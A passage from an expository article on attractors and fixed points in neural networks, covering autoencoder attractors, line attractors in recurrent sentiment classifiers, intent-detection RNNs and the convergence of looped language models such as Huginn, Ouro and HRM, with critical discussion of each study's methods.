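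The paths to the attractors remained informative even when the end states were similar. Fumero and colleagues measured the average distance between the states on a path and the attractors of the training images. As training went on, this score became better at separating paths that began at noise from those that began at training images. This makes sense because an end state depends only on which basin a run started in, while the path also depends on where in the basin it started.

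### Rebuilding images from the attractors of noise

If attractors reflect what a network has learned, it might be possible to extract some of that knowledge without any data. Fumero and colleagues tried this on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, which compresses images before the diffusion model works on them. They drew 4,096 random latent vectors, as many as the latent space has dimensions, and repeatedly decoded and re-encoded each one. They then used the end states as a dictionary, a set of vectors to combine to approximate the latent vectors of real images.

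The approximation used an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Start with the latent vector of an image and an empty selection.
2. Find the dictionary element that aligns best with the part of the vector not yet explained, and add it to the selection.
3. Recompute the amounts of all selected elements so that their sum comes as close as possible to the vector.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the selection reaches a chosen size, then decode the sum into an image.

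The test used 500 images from each of six collections: LAION-2B and ImageNet (general images from the web), CIFAR100 (small photographs of objects), Places365 (scenes), EuroSAT (satellite images) and PatchCamelyon (microscope images of tissue). On all six, the attractors gave a lower error than a random orthogonal basis, a set of 4,096 random directions at right angles to each other. The same was true for the larger autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL.

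The result shows that repetition turns noise into something more like the latent vectors of real images. But a random basis is an easy baseline to beat, because it contains no information about images. With 5 per cent of its elements, or about 205, it captures only around 28 per cent of the squared length of a typical vector, whatever the vector represents. In the latent vectors of real images, neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A random basis doesn't exploit this regularity, but a basis of smooth waves, like the one in JPEG compression, would, and it can be built without using the network's weights. The decoded attractors look like geometric patterns and textures, so much of their advantage over a random basis might come from the same regularity.

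A stronger test would compare the attractors with a wave basis, with the principal components of real latent vectors, and with the random vectors after only one or two steps. If the vectors from these early steps did as well as the attractors, the improvement would come from passing noise through the autoencoder, and convergence would be irrelevant.

Fumero and colleagues call the method data-free, which is accurate for the dictionary because computing it requires only the network. The reconstructions do use data, since the algorithm selects and weights dictionary elements separately for each test image. The dictionary can therefore contain useful general patterns without containing any particular training image. In the experiments on small memorising autoencoders, by contrast, applying the network repeatedly, starting from noise, recovered the training photographs themselves.

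### Detecting unfamiliar images from their paths

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data, so that a user knows when not to rely on the model's output. Fumero and colleagues considered two possible signs of such an input. Its path might lead to an attractor that no training image reaches, or it might approach a training attractor at an unusual speed. Their score combines the two by averaging the distance to the training attractors over all states on the path.

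They tested the score on ViT-MAE, an autoencoder trained to fill in masked parts of ImageNet images. They computed the reference attractors from 2,000 images, stopping each run after at most 500 steps. The movement per step fell towards zero roughly exponentially, which is better evidence of convergence than the paper gives for most of its other large models. The unfamiliar images came from two collections of scenes (SUN397 and Places365), one of textures, and one of plants and animals (iNaturalist).

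The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. The three baselines were the reconstruction error, the average distance to the nearest training examples, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training average, relative to how much the features usually vary in that direction.

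| Score | SUN397 | Places365 | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of path to attractors | 91.2 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 91.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.6 | 32.4 | 89.4 | 68.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| Reconstruction error | 49.5 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 23.6 |

The attractor score had the highest AUROC on every collection, but its lead varied greatly. The Mahalanobis distance came within about 3 points of it on textures and about 4 on iNaturalist. A second measure was the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. On iNaturalist, this share was 30 per cent for the attractor score and 31 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance. On the two scene collections, it was about 30 per cent for the attractor score, but 82 and 88 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance.

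The nearest-neighbour baseline was probably weaker than it needed to be. It averaged the distance over K = 2,000 neighbours, whereas the method usually looks for a few training examples that closely resemble the input. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per category, so 2,000 neighbours must include images from other categories even if the search covers the full training set. If the search covered only 2,000 images, the score would be the average distance to all of them rather than to the nearest ones. The baseline's AUROC of 32.4 on Places365 is well below chance, so it tended to rate Places365 images as more familiar than ImageNet images. Reversing the score would have given 67.6. A comparison with several smaller values of K would be fairer.

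The choice of familiar images may matter even more. Fumero and colleagues describe the 2,000 ImageNet images as test samples and also compute the attractors from them. If the same images served as the familiar examples in the evaluation, each of their paths would end at a reference attractor by construction, while the paths of unfamiliar images need not. The attractor score could then separate the two groups even if new ImageNet images scored no better than the unfamiliar ones. The evaluation needs ImageNet images that were not used to compute the attractors, and the paper's description does not establish that it had them.

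It is also unclear how much the path contributes. The paper does not compare the average over the path with a simpler score, the distance from an image's initial latent vector to the attractors, which requires no repetition for the test image. If the two performed equally well, the attractors would merely be good reference points. Repetition can take up to 500 passes through the encoder and decoder for each image, whereas the baselines require one.

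### Models without a decoder

Most networks are not autoencoders, so E(D(z)) is undefined for them. An image classifier, for instance, maps a picture to a category but has no decoder to reconstruct the picture. Fumero and colleagues suggest training a separate autoencoder on such a model's activations. This could be a sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers already use to break the activations of language models into many rarely active features. However, the attractors would then belong to the sparse autoencoder and could reflect its own penalties as much as anything in the language model.

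Fumero and colleagues tested a related approach on DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two image encoders that normally have no decoder. They used decoders that other researchers had trained while keeping the encoders fixed. Starting from 500 ImageNet images, they applied the encoder and decoder in turn 300 times. The difference between successive decoded images fell towards zero. The change between successive latent vectors, called the residual, fell at first but levelled off at around step 150, and the length of the latent vectors stayed bounded.

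Fumero and colleagues infer that the Jacobian's eigenvalues were approaching 1, and that the state had either reached a larger attracting set or was still converging very slowly. Other explanations are possible, such as a cycle. A state on a cycle also keeps moving within a bounded region, as in the one-unit network with the step −tanh(2z), even though the slopes along that cycle are well below 1 in absolute value. The latent vectors kept moving while the images stayed almost identical. Since each new latent vector is the encoding of the current image, the encoder must be turning very small differences between images into noticeably larger differences between latent vectors.

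Even a residual that shrinks towards zero does not prove that the state converges to a point. For example, a state could spiral in towards a circle of radius 1 from outside. If its distance from the circle is d, each step turns it around the centre by d radians and reduces d to d/(1 + d). Starting from d = 1, the distance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The movements shrink towards zero and the state remains in a bounded region, but the angles 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up without limit. After 300 steps, the state has gone round the circle once and moves by only about 0.003 per step, so a plot of the residuals up to then would look like convergence. The state completes a second round after about 160,000 steps in total and keeps circling without settling at any point.

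A steady exponential fall in step size is stronger evidence of convergence, because steps that shrink by a fixed factor each time add up to a finite distance. It doesn't show whether the end state attracts nearby states from every direction, or whether different inputs lead to different end states. An average over many inputs can also hide a minority of runs that never converge.

These limits matter most for the paper's test of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Neither has an encoder and a decoder in the required sense, so Fumero and colleagues used the whole stack of layers as the repeated step. They took the vectors that the model computes just before it predicts the next token and fed them back in at the first layer, in place of the input token vectors. Over 300 repetitions from 1,000 text samples, the residuals fell and the length of the vectors stayed bounded. The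 architecture may explain the bounded length. Both models rescale each vector to a roughly standard length before the prediction, so the vectors cannot grow without limit if the repeated step includes this rescaling.

In normal use, both models convert their final vectors into a token and then read that token's own vector, instead of feeding the final vectors back in directly as they do here. The conversion discards most of the information in the final vectors. Fumero and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and leave the analysis of any attractors to later work. The first check would be whether texts on different subjects reach different end states, because the residuals would fall just as smoothly if all 1,000 samples converged to the same vector, and that attractor would contain no information about the text.

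## Reading a sentiment classifier from its line of fixed points

The clearest case of researchers interpreting an attractor comes from recurrent networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found that these networks keep a running estimate of the sentiment as a position on a line of slow points. Each word moves the state along the line, and the position after the last word determines the classification.

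The networks were trained on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. After the last token of a review, a network computes the score w·h + b from its latent state h, where the readout weights w and the constant b are learned. The network classifies the review as positive if the score is above zero.

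### The line and its time scales

The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. This one has hundreds of units, and plots of their individual activity look like noise. But two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the trained network's states. Before training, the states were spread over many more directions.

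Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for slow points with no input by minimising the movement q, starting from many states the network had visited. They found about 500, close to a single curve whose main direction matched the readout weights. This match makes the curve readable, because movement at right angles to the readout weights would leave the score unchanged. When they started the network from states it had visited during reviews and gave it no further input, its state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

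The Jacobian's eigenvalues explain both the quick stop and the memory. At each slow point, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens, the next two had about 100, and the rest decayed faster. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, a displacement keeps about 84 per cent of its size if the time constant is 1,000, but only 17 per cent if it is 100.

A time constant of 1,000 corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999, so the state may still drift slowly along the line, but reviews are far too short for this drift to matter.

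### A review, word by word

Suppose that in the review "The pizza was good but the service was awful", "good" moves the state by 1 along the line, "awful" moves it by −2, and the other words do not move it. The state starts at 0 and stays there until "good" takes it to 1. Each step multiplies the state by 0.999, so it falls only to 0.996 over the next four words. Then "awful" takes it to about −1.005. If the readout's boundary between positive and negative is at 0, the network classifies the review as negative.

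To check that real words behave this way, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took a list of positive, negative and neutral words from a separate bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order. In the LSTM, positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects.

The immediate push is not the same as the lasting effect. If x is the input vector of a word, its immediate push is Bx, where B is the Jacobian with respect to the input. After k more tokens, the part that remains along the slowest direction is

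λᵏ (ℓ·Bx) r.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue and r its eigenvector. The left eigenvector ℓ measures how much of a push ends up along r. ℓ and r can point in different directions. For example, the matrix [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]] leaves every point on the x-axis unchanged, so r is (1, 0), but ℓ is (1, 1). A push of (0, 1) starts at right angles to the axis, but each multiplication by the matrix turns it toward the axis. It becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25) and eventually (1, 0), which moves the state one unit along the line.

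All along the line in the LSTM, ℓ·Bx was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The vector r pointed along the line much more closely than random vectors did. Words therefore add to a stored total in much the same way whatever the total already is.

### How accurate the linear account is

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared each step of the LSTM with the step predicted by the linear approximation at the nearest slow point. The typical error was about 10 per cent of the length of the state vector. A single word may move the state by only a small fraction of that length, so the error could be large relative to the step itself. The error from predicting no movement would be a useful baseline.

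Over many steps, the linear prediction drifted away from the LSTM's real path, and it classified whole reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. This is partly because errors along the line last as long as the evidence stored there, while errors across it die out within a few tokens. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent less accurate than the LSTM. The task is therefore nearly linear, and the loss of accuracy comes from approximating this particular network step by step.

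They repeated the analysis on two other gated architectures, the GRU and the update gate RNN, and on a "vanilla" network without gates. These were the accuracies on test reviews, in per cent:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Vanilla | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
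| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

Nearly all of the twelve networks had the same kind of line. One exception was the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. Networks trained on the same task can still differ in other ways.

A perfect line attractor that adds a fixed amount for each word would do exactly what a bag-of-words model does. On IMDB, none of the recurrent networks beat that model, so counting words could account for all their accuracy. On Yelp, the gated networks were 1.7 to 2.5 points better, which the line alone can't explain.

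### How "not" and "very" change later words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo attributed the gated networks' advantage over the bag-of-words model to word order. When they shuffled the words in each Yelp review, the gated networks lost about 4 points of accuracy, which brought them close to the bag-of-words model's accuracy. The vanilla network, which had no such advantage, was hardly affected.

To see how a network handles word order, the researchers first built an artificial language in which they knew the correct sentiment score. It had five sentiment words with values from −2 to 2, a word like "extremely" that doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" that reversed the values of the next four. They trained a GRU to report the running total after every word. The trained network had a line attractor, and the two modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it. The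 state stayed off the line for one token after "extremely" and four after "not", matching the number of words each modifier affected.

Being off the line matters because the network's step is nonlinear, so the matrix B depends on the current state. The same word can therefore push the state one way from the line and another way from beside it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated this dependence as

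B(h) ≈ B(h\*) + Σ ((h − h\*)·mₚ) Aₚ,

where h\* is a point on the line, each mₚ is a direction away from it, and each Aₚ is a fixed matrix. The further the state lies from the line along mₚ, the more Aₚ alters the effect of the next word. In a GRU trained on Yelp, three such terms captured 98 per cent of the variation in B after modifier words.

For example, suppose that "good" normally adds 1 to the total, and that "not" displaces the state by 1 in a direction where each unit of displacement lowers the contribution of "good" by 2. Directly after "not", "good" then adds 1 − 2 = −1. If the displacement decays with a time constant of 4.3 tokens, it halves after three tokens, and "good" adds about 0. After ten tokens "good" adds 0.8, and the negation has almost worn off.

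In real reviews nobody had marked the modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed B. Most words changed it very little. The few with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". Some of the unexpected words make sense in reviews, where "zero stars" and "five stars" mean opposite things.

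Two directions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation among the states that modifiers led to. Words such as "not" and "never" lay in one part of the plane spanned by these directions, and intensifiers such as "very" and "extremely" lay in another. The mean time constants along the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so after ten tokens about 2 per cent of a displacement remains along the first and 10 per cent along the second. Neither direction showed up in the two principal components that displayed the line clearly, so an analysis restricted to the directions of greatest variance would have missed how the network handles negation.

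Interventions support this account. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from the state at every step, the GRU kept counting sentiment words but ignored "not" and "extremely". Its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

They also found that the GRU gives extra weight to the start and end of a review. Early words count for more because the learned initial state lies off the line, where an intensifier would put it. The last words count for more because part of each word's effect on the state takes about 50 tokens to fade. Neither bias changes accuracy much. Cancelling the first reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68 (0.17 percentage points), and adding 50 blank tokens to cancel the second reduced it by 20.

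The most demanding test was to build the explanation into a simpler model. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo extended the bag-of-words model with modifiers whose effects fade over time and with extra weight for the start and end of a review. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU. The extended model has about six times as many weights, so some of the gain may come from flexibility, but a version with only 800 extra parameters closed half the gap. On IMDB, the full version closed only about 60 per cent of the gap to the best network, an LSTM, so some of what that LSTM does remains unexplained.

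### More than two classes

A single line can't represent a choice among several unordered topics. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that the slow points form a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. In general, N classes gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions rather than N, because raising the scores of all classes equally doesn't change which is highest. The state can rest anywhere in the shape, and its position records the relative evidence for each class so far.

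The shape formed by the slow points depended on the labels. In networks that predicted one to five stars, the slow points formed a plane, with one direction for sentiment and another roughly for intensity, so "horrible" did not have the same effect as several uses of "poor". For two emotions that could occur together or separately, they formed a square. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from word counts in the training data, without looking at the network.

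The SNIPS dataset departs from this pattern. It contains 14,484 requests to a voice assistant, each with one of seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The N − 1 rule predicts six dimensions. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, found that fewer were often enough to account for 95 per cent of the variance, with no loss of accuracy. Instead of a continuous shape, they found a handful of attractors and saddles:

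| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Although none of these networks has an attractor for each of the seven intents, the states after the last word formed seven compact clusters, one per intent. Each cluster lay almost exactly in the direction of the readout weights for its intent. The network picks the intent whose weights have the largest dot product with the final state. Seven weight vectors could do this even in a plane, if they pointed in seven directions around a circle, so a network can choose correctly without tracking all six relative scores.

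We can thus read a request's intent from the network's state at the end of the sentence, but not from where that state would settle. A request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark" has five words, and the network produces its output after the fifth, whether or not the state is near an attractor. If the network kept running without input and settled at one of three attractors, some requests with different intents would have to end at the same one. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues left the role of the attractors and their basins to later work.

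The arrangement may differ because the requests are short, and a network that reads five or ten words has little need to hold evidence for hundreds of steps. The search criterion could also contribute. Both studies used a limit of 10⁻⁸, but the sentiment study applied it to the average squared movement per unit and the intent study to half the total squared movement. For 16 units, the intent study's criterion is eight times as strict, and it may have excluded slow points that the sentiment study's criterion would have accepted.

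Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) extend this work in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*. They suggest that attractors can be seen as the centres of the regions for each intent, but the counts above contradict this. Their analysis of ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which one intent makes up about 74 per cent of the examples, is more useful. The network's final states formed separate clusters for common intents but overlapped for most rare ones. The cluster for flight-number enquiries was fairly distinct, but the readout weights pointed in a different direction, and the network recognised only two of the eight test examples. This mismatch is a plausible explanation for the errors, but eight examples are few, and the explanation concerns the geometry of final states rather than attractors.

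### Why this attractor was readable

In the sentiment studies, unlike in most interpretability work, the researchers knew in advance which quantity the network had to compute. A network that classifies reviews needs something like a running total of positive and negative evidence, and a bag-of-words model independently estimated how much each word should add to or subtract from that total. Without that estimate, a line of slow points would have shown that the network stores one continuous quantity, but not which one.

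The search was practical because the memory used few dimensions. With one slow direction for the total and two or three for modifiers, a few hundred slow points were enough to describe it. Because the readout is linear, w determines how much a shift of the final state along the line changes the score. If the readout had several nonlinear layers, the same shift could have different effects depending on where it occurred.

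The interpretation's predictions could also have failed, if neutral words had moved the state as much as emotional ones, or if removing the modifier directions had done no more damage than removing random ones. The SNIPS networks met the first three conditions too, with known labels, few dimensions and a linear readout, but they lack a test that connects the attractors to the answers.

### From recurrent networks to larger models

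These classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, because transformers have replaced recurrent networks in most language tasks, but part of the finding has carried over. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, across a range of models, a single direction in the latent space captures most of a text's sentiment. Removing this direction eliminated 76 per cent of the models' above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Removing it only at commas, where the models had summarised the sentiment of the preceding words, caused nearly half of that loss.

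This direction is readable, but it isn't evidence of a line attractor. The recurrent classifier needs slow points because it has to preserve its total through every later step. A transformer can use attention to retrieve sentiment stored at a comma many tokens earlier, so the sentiment doesn't have to persist through repeated updates of a single state.

*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) applies the dynamical approach to language models, studying how their latent states move as they reason, and cites the 2019 study as a forerunner. It reports an oscillation that looks much the same across subjects and model sizes, and attributes it to the transformer architecture rather than to the task. In the sentiment networks, by contrast, architectures with different gates arrived at the same line, and the task determined what that line represented.

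## Fixed points and cycles in models that loop their layers

The sentiment classifiers repeat their step once per word, so each new word changes the map. A looped model takes in the whole prompt before its layers start repeating, so the map can stay the same on every pass. Because the layers repeat in normal use, any attractors can directly affect the model's answers.

### How a looped model computes

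Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, has three parts. The first two layers, called the prelude, turn the prompt into vectors e. The next four layers, the loop, repeatedly update a latent state z that starts as random numbers, and each pass computes z(t+1) = f(z(t), e). The last two layers, the coda, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 passes, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although it has weights for only eight.

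The state contains one vector for each token of the prompt, and these vectors can settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) measures how much each token's vector changes per pass in Huginn and counts it as converged when the change falls below 2 per cent. Later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones.

If the passes lead towards a fixed point, a model can also solve for that point directly. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, use a root-finding algorithm to search for a state z\* for which f(z\*, e) = z\*, and treat that state as the result of the computation. The algorithm runs until the state hardly changes, so the designer does not have to choose a number of passes.

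This definition also reduces the memory needed for training. Suppose a small change in the weights shifts the result of one pass by b. The fixed point then shifts by (I − J)⁻¹b, where J is the Jacobian of f at the fixed point. In one dimension this is b/(1 − λ), so with a slope λ of 0.9 the fixed point moves ten times as far as the result of a single pass. The formula can be evaluated at the fixed point alone, so the computer does not have to store the passes that led there. Many later models are trained with a simpler approximation that uses b itself as the shift. This "one-step gradient" is accurate if J is close to zero, but with a slope of 0.9 it is too small by a factor of ten.

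A solver can settle at a fixed point that the plain loop would move away from. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes one simple method, damping, in which each update moves the state only a fraction β of the way to f(z). Damping keeps the same fixed points but changes an eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian of f to 1 − β + βλ. For example, f(z) = −tanh(2z) has a slope of −2 at 0, so plain repetition ends in a cycle. With β = ½, the slope becomes −½ and the state settles at 0. When a model uses a solver, its end state may be an attractor of the solver's procedure but not of f.

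### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four looped language models. One of them, the retrofitted Llama, was an ordinary model until other researchers turned its middle layers into a loop.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Usual loops in training | Input fed in on every pass | Settles |
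|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

They gave each model 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, along with the worked solutions. They ran the loop 128 times and treated the last state as an approximate fixed point. After every earlier loop, they measured how far each layer's state was from it. In three models the distance fell quickly and then stayed small, but Ouro kept drifting.

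The distance to the last state must be zero at loop 128 even in a model that never settles, so the earlier it falls, the stronger the evidence that the model settles. The change from one loop to the next is less informative because it became small in Ouro too, and small changes can add up to a large drift.

The comparison doesn't show why Ouro differs from Huginn. A run of 128 loops is 32 times as long as Ouro's runs in training, but only four times as long as Huginn's. Ouro also receives the input only once, and it rescales its vectors at different places in the network. In normal use, Ouro stops after about four loops, long before most of this drift occurs.

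### Why each layer has its own fixed point

Researchers can record the state after any layer of the loop, and the state settles at a different point after each layer. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer loop adds 3 to a number and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the state after each full pass is 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, approaching 3. The state after the first layer is 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. Once the loop has settled, the state moves from 3 to 6 and back on every pass.

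Blayney and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of layers. If B₁ to B_k are the layers and X is a fixed point of the whole loop, then B_k(…B₁(X)…) = X. Applying B₁ to both sides shows that B₁(X) is a fixed point of the loop that starts at the second layer and ends with the first. The same argument works for every other layer. The state therefore follows a closed path with one fixed point per layer, and a plot of the retrofitted Llama's states shows such a path. Unlike in the cycle of −tanh(2z), the state is the same after every full pass.

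The attention patterns settle too. A layer uses the same query and key matrices on every pass, so its attention pattern can change only if its input changes. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in the pattern is at most Bκ/√d times the change in the input, where B is an upper limit on the size of the input, κ is the norm of the product of the query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of the keys. Over eight loops, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, whose patterns drifted only at later loops.

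A person can then describe a settled loop layer by layer, much like an ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and compared this profile for each pass with that of an ordinary model. The average correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The retrofitted Llama's result is the least surprising, because that model started with the weights of the Llama model used for comparison. Parcae is better evidence that training can lead a loop to repeat the stages of an ordinary model, because it learned them from scratch.

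### What feeding the input in again does

If the loop receives the prompt only as its starting state, f is the same for every prompt, and so are its fixed points. The prompt can then affect the end state only by determining which basin the run starts in. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points of such a loop are isolated. If the state stays within a bounded region, there are finitely many.

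When a looped model receives the input on every pass, each prompt defines its own map, so the fixed point can depend on the prompt. For example, suppose the input is a number e and the state x starts at e. Repeating the step x → 0.5x converges to 0 for every e, while repeating x → 0.5x + e converges to 2e.

An experiment in *Solve the Loop*, by Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), supports this account. They trained language models with 60 million parameters in which a loop refines a first guess at the output. When the loop received the guess at every step, 99.7 per cent of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps, compared with 12.4 per cent when the guess served only as the starting state. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34 in the first case and 52 in the second.

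If the input is too strong, the loop can settle on a useless state. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) varied the strength of the input in a looped model that solves Sudoku puzzles. At the strength learned in training, 0.47, the state reached an attracting fixed point on 91 per cent of puzzles. At 0.1 it did not converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few steps to a single fixed point that did not solve the puzzle, probably because the input outweighed the previous state and the model could not build on its earlier passes.

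Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effect of the design from that of training. Most of the designs settled with repeated input, and none settled without it. A model that rescaled its vectors in the same places as Ouro remained unstable even with repeated input, so Ouro's drift may have more than one cause.

### What the spectral radii do and do not show

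Part of this effect follows from a linear approximation. One pass can take the form

z(t+1) = Az(t) + Ce + R(z(t), e),

where A and C are matrices and R is the nonlinear part. If we ignore R, the state converges from every start only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. Without repeated input, the residual stream carries the old state over unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. With repeated input, a learned matrix combines the state with the input. The usual random starting values for this matrix give A a spectral radius below 1 when the latent space has many dimensions.

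In the trained models, Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.24 for Huginn and 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for the retrofitted Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2. If each pass were linear and multiplied the influence of the starting state by 0.5, ten passes would reduce that influence to about a thousandth.

As Blayney and colleagues point out, the figure for Huginn is hard to interpret because Huginn rescales its residual stream and the equation does not apply to it. The same is true of Ouro. The equation does apply to the retrofitted models, but the approximation leaves out R, which contains everything the attention and feedforward layers add. Stability depends on the Jacobian of the whole pass, which is A plus the Jacobian of R.

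A spectral radius of A below 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for the full model to converge to one point. In one dimension, the step z → 0.5z + tanh(2z) has A = 0.5, but its slope at 0 is 2.5, so the fixed point at 0 repels and the state ends near 2 or −2. The step z → z − 0.5 tanh(z) has A = 1 but converges to 0 from every starting point.

Blayney and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by replacing A in a small Parcae model with a single number ρ and training versions with values from 0.25 to 1. They trained with at most 16 loops and tested with up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose when the model ran more loops than in training, whereas with ρ = 0.25 both stayed steady. So in this architecture, carrying over the whole old state causes the instability. The published results for the larger models fit this pattern, since extra loops make Ouro's answers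 worse but leave Huginn's as good or better.

### How a growing vector can look settled

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so successive states can have a similarity near 1 without converging. Suppose a state starts at (1, 0) and every pass adds (0, 1). After ten passes it is (1, 10), and after eleven it is (1, 11). The cosine similarity between these two states is 0.99996, but the state still moves one unit per pass and never converges.

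The same happened in one of the random-weight designs without repeated input. The residual stream grew without limit, so each pass's addition became small relative to the existing vector, and the cosine similarity between successive states approached 1. Reporting the vector's length or the Euclidean distance between states shows that the states are not converging.

A looped model's output may settle even if its state keeps growing. This can happen if the model rescales the final state to a standard length before the prediction, which removes the growth. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* calls a state a "joint fixed point" if another pass changes it but leaves the rescaled result the same. Whether such a model has "converged" depends on whether a researcher measures the state before or after rescaling.

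Cosine similarity also affects estimates of how often a model fails to settle. Huginn's designers had noticed that some tokens' states orbit or drift steadily in one direction. When Blayney and colleagues classified all tokens in the GSM8K test set, they found that only 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens orbited or drifted. A long opening instruction that gave the model a persona raised the share to 0.14 per cent. But they counted a token as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its last state in nine out of ten loops. That threshold allows an angle of 18 degrees, so a small orbit is counted as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages vary considerably with them.

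The role of such orbits is unknown. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), an orbit might be either part of the computation or a disturbance that decays slowly after the rest of the state has settled.

### Wrong answers at fixed points

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 2025) is a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a latent state. After training on variations of 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles, it solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme collection. Its training uses the one-step gradient, which its designers justified by assuming that the state stops changing once the model has found the solution. Ren and Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*

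On the difficult puzzles, HRM was stable and kept a correct solution once it had one. Ren and Liu then took completed grids and blanked out a single row or cell. HRM remained stable on only about 75 per cent of these very easy puzzles. It often found the solution in the first few passes and then changed it to a wrong one. Sometimes it never found the solution, even with one cell missing.

They attribute the failures to HRM having trained only on difficult puzzles, which gave it little training on nearly complete grids. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The solution became a reliable fixed point only after training covered the states near it. The failures on easy puzzles then disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9 per cent.

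Many of the remaining errors came from states that settled in the wrong place. Ren and Liu describe four kinds of run:

- The state reaches the solution within a few passes.
- The state lingers near a wrong answer for many passes, then suddenly jumps to the solution.
- The state wanders or oscillates without finding anything.
- The state converges to a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong answer.

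For one puzzle of the second kind, they started HRM from many points on a plane through the latent space. Runs that began closer to the solution reached it in one or two passes. Runs that began closer to the wrong answer stayed there for many passes or until the run ended. A clear border separated the two groups of starting points.

HRM's update is deterministic and the puzzle doesn't change, so a state that enters an attractor's basin cannot leave it. Ren and Liu call both points attractors, but in some runs the state eventually escapes one of them, and that point must be a saddle or a slow point. The wrong answers at which the state stays could be attractors.

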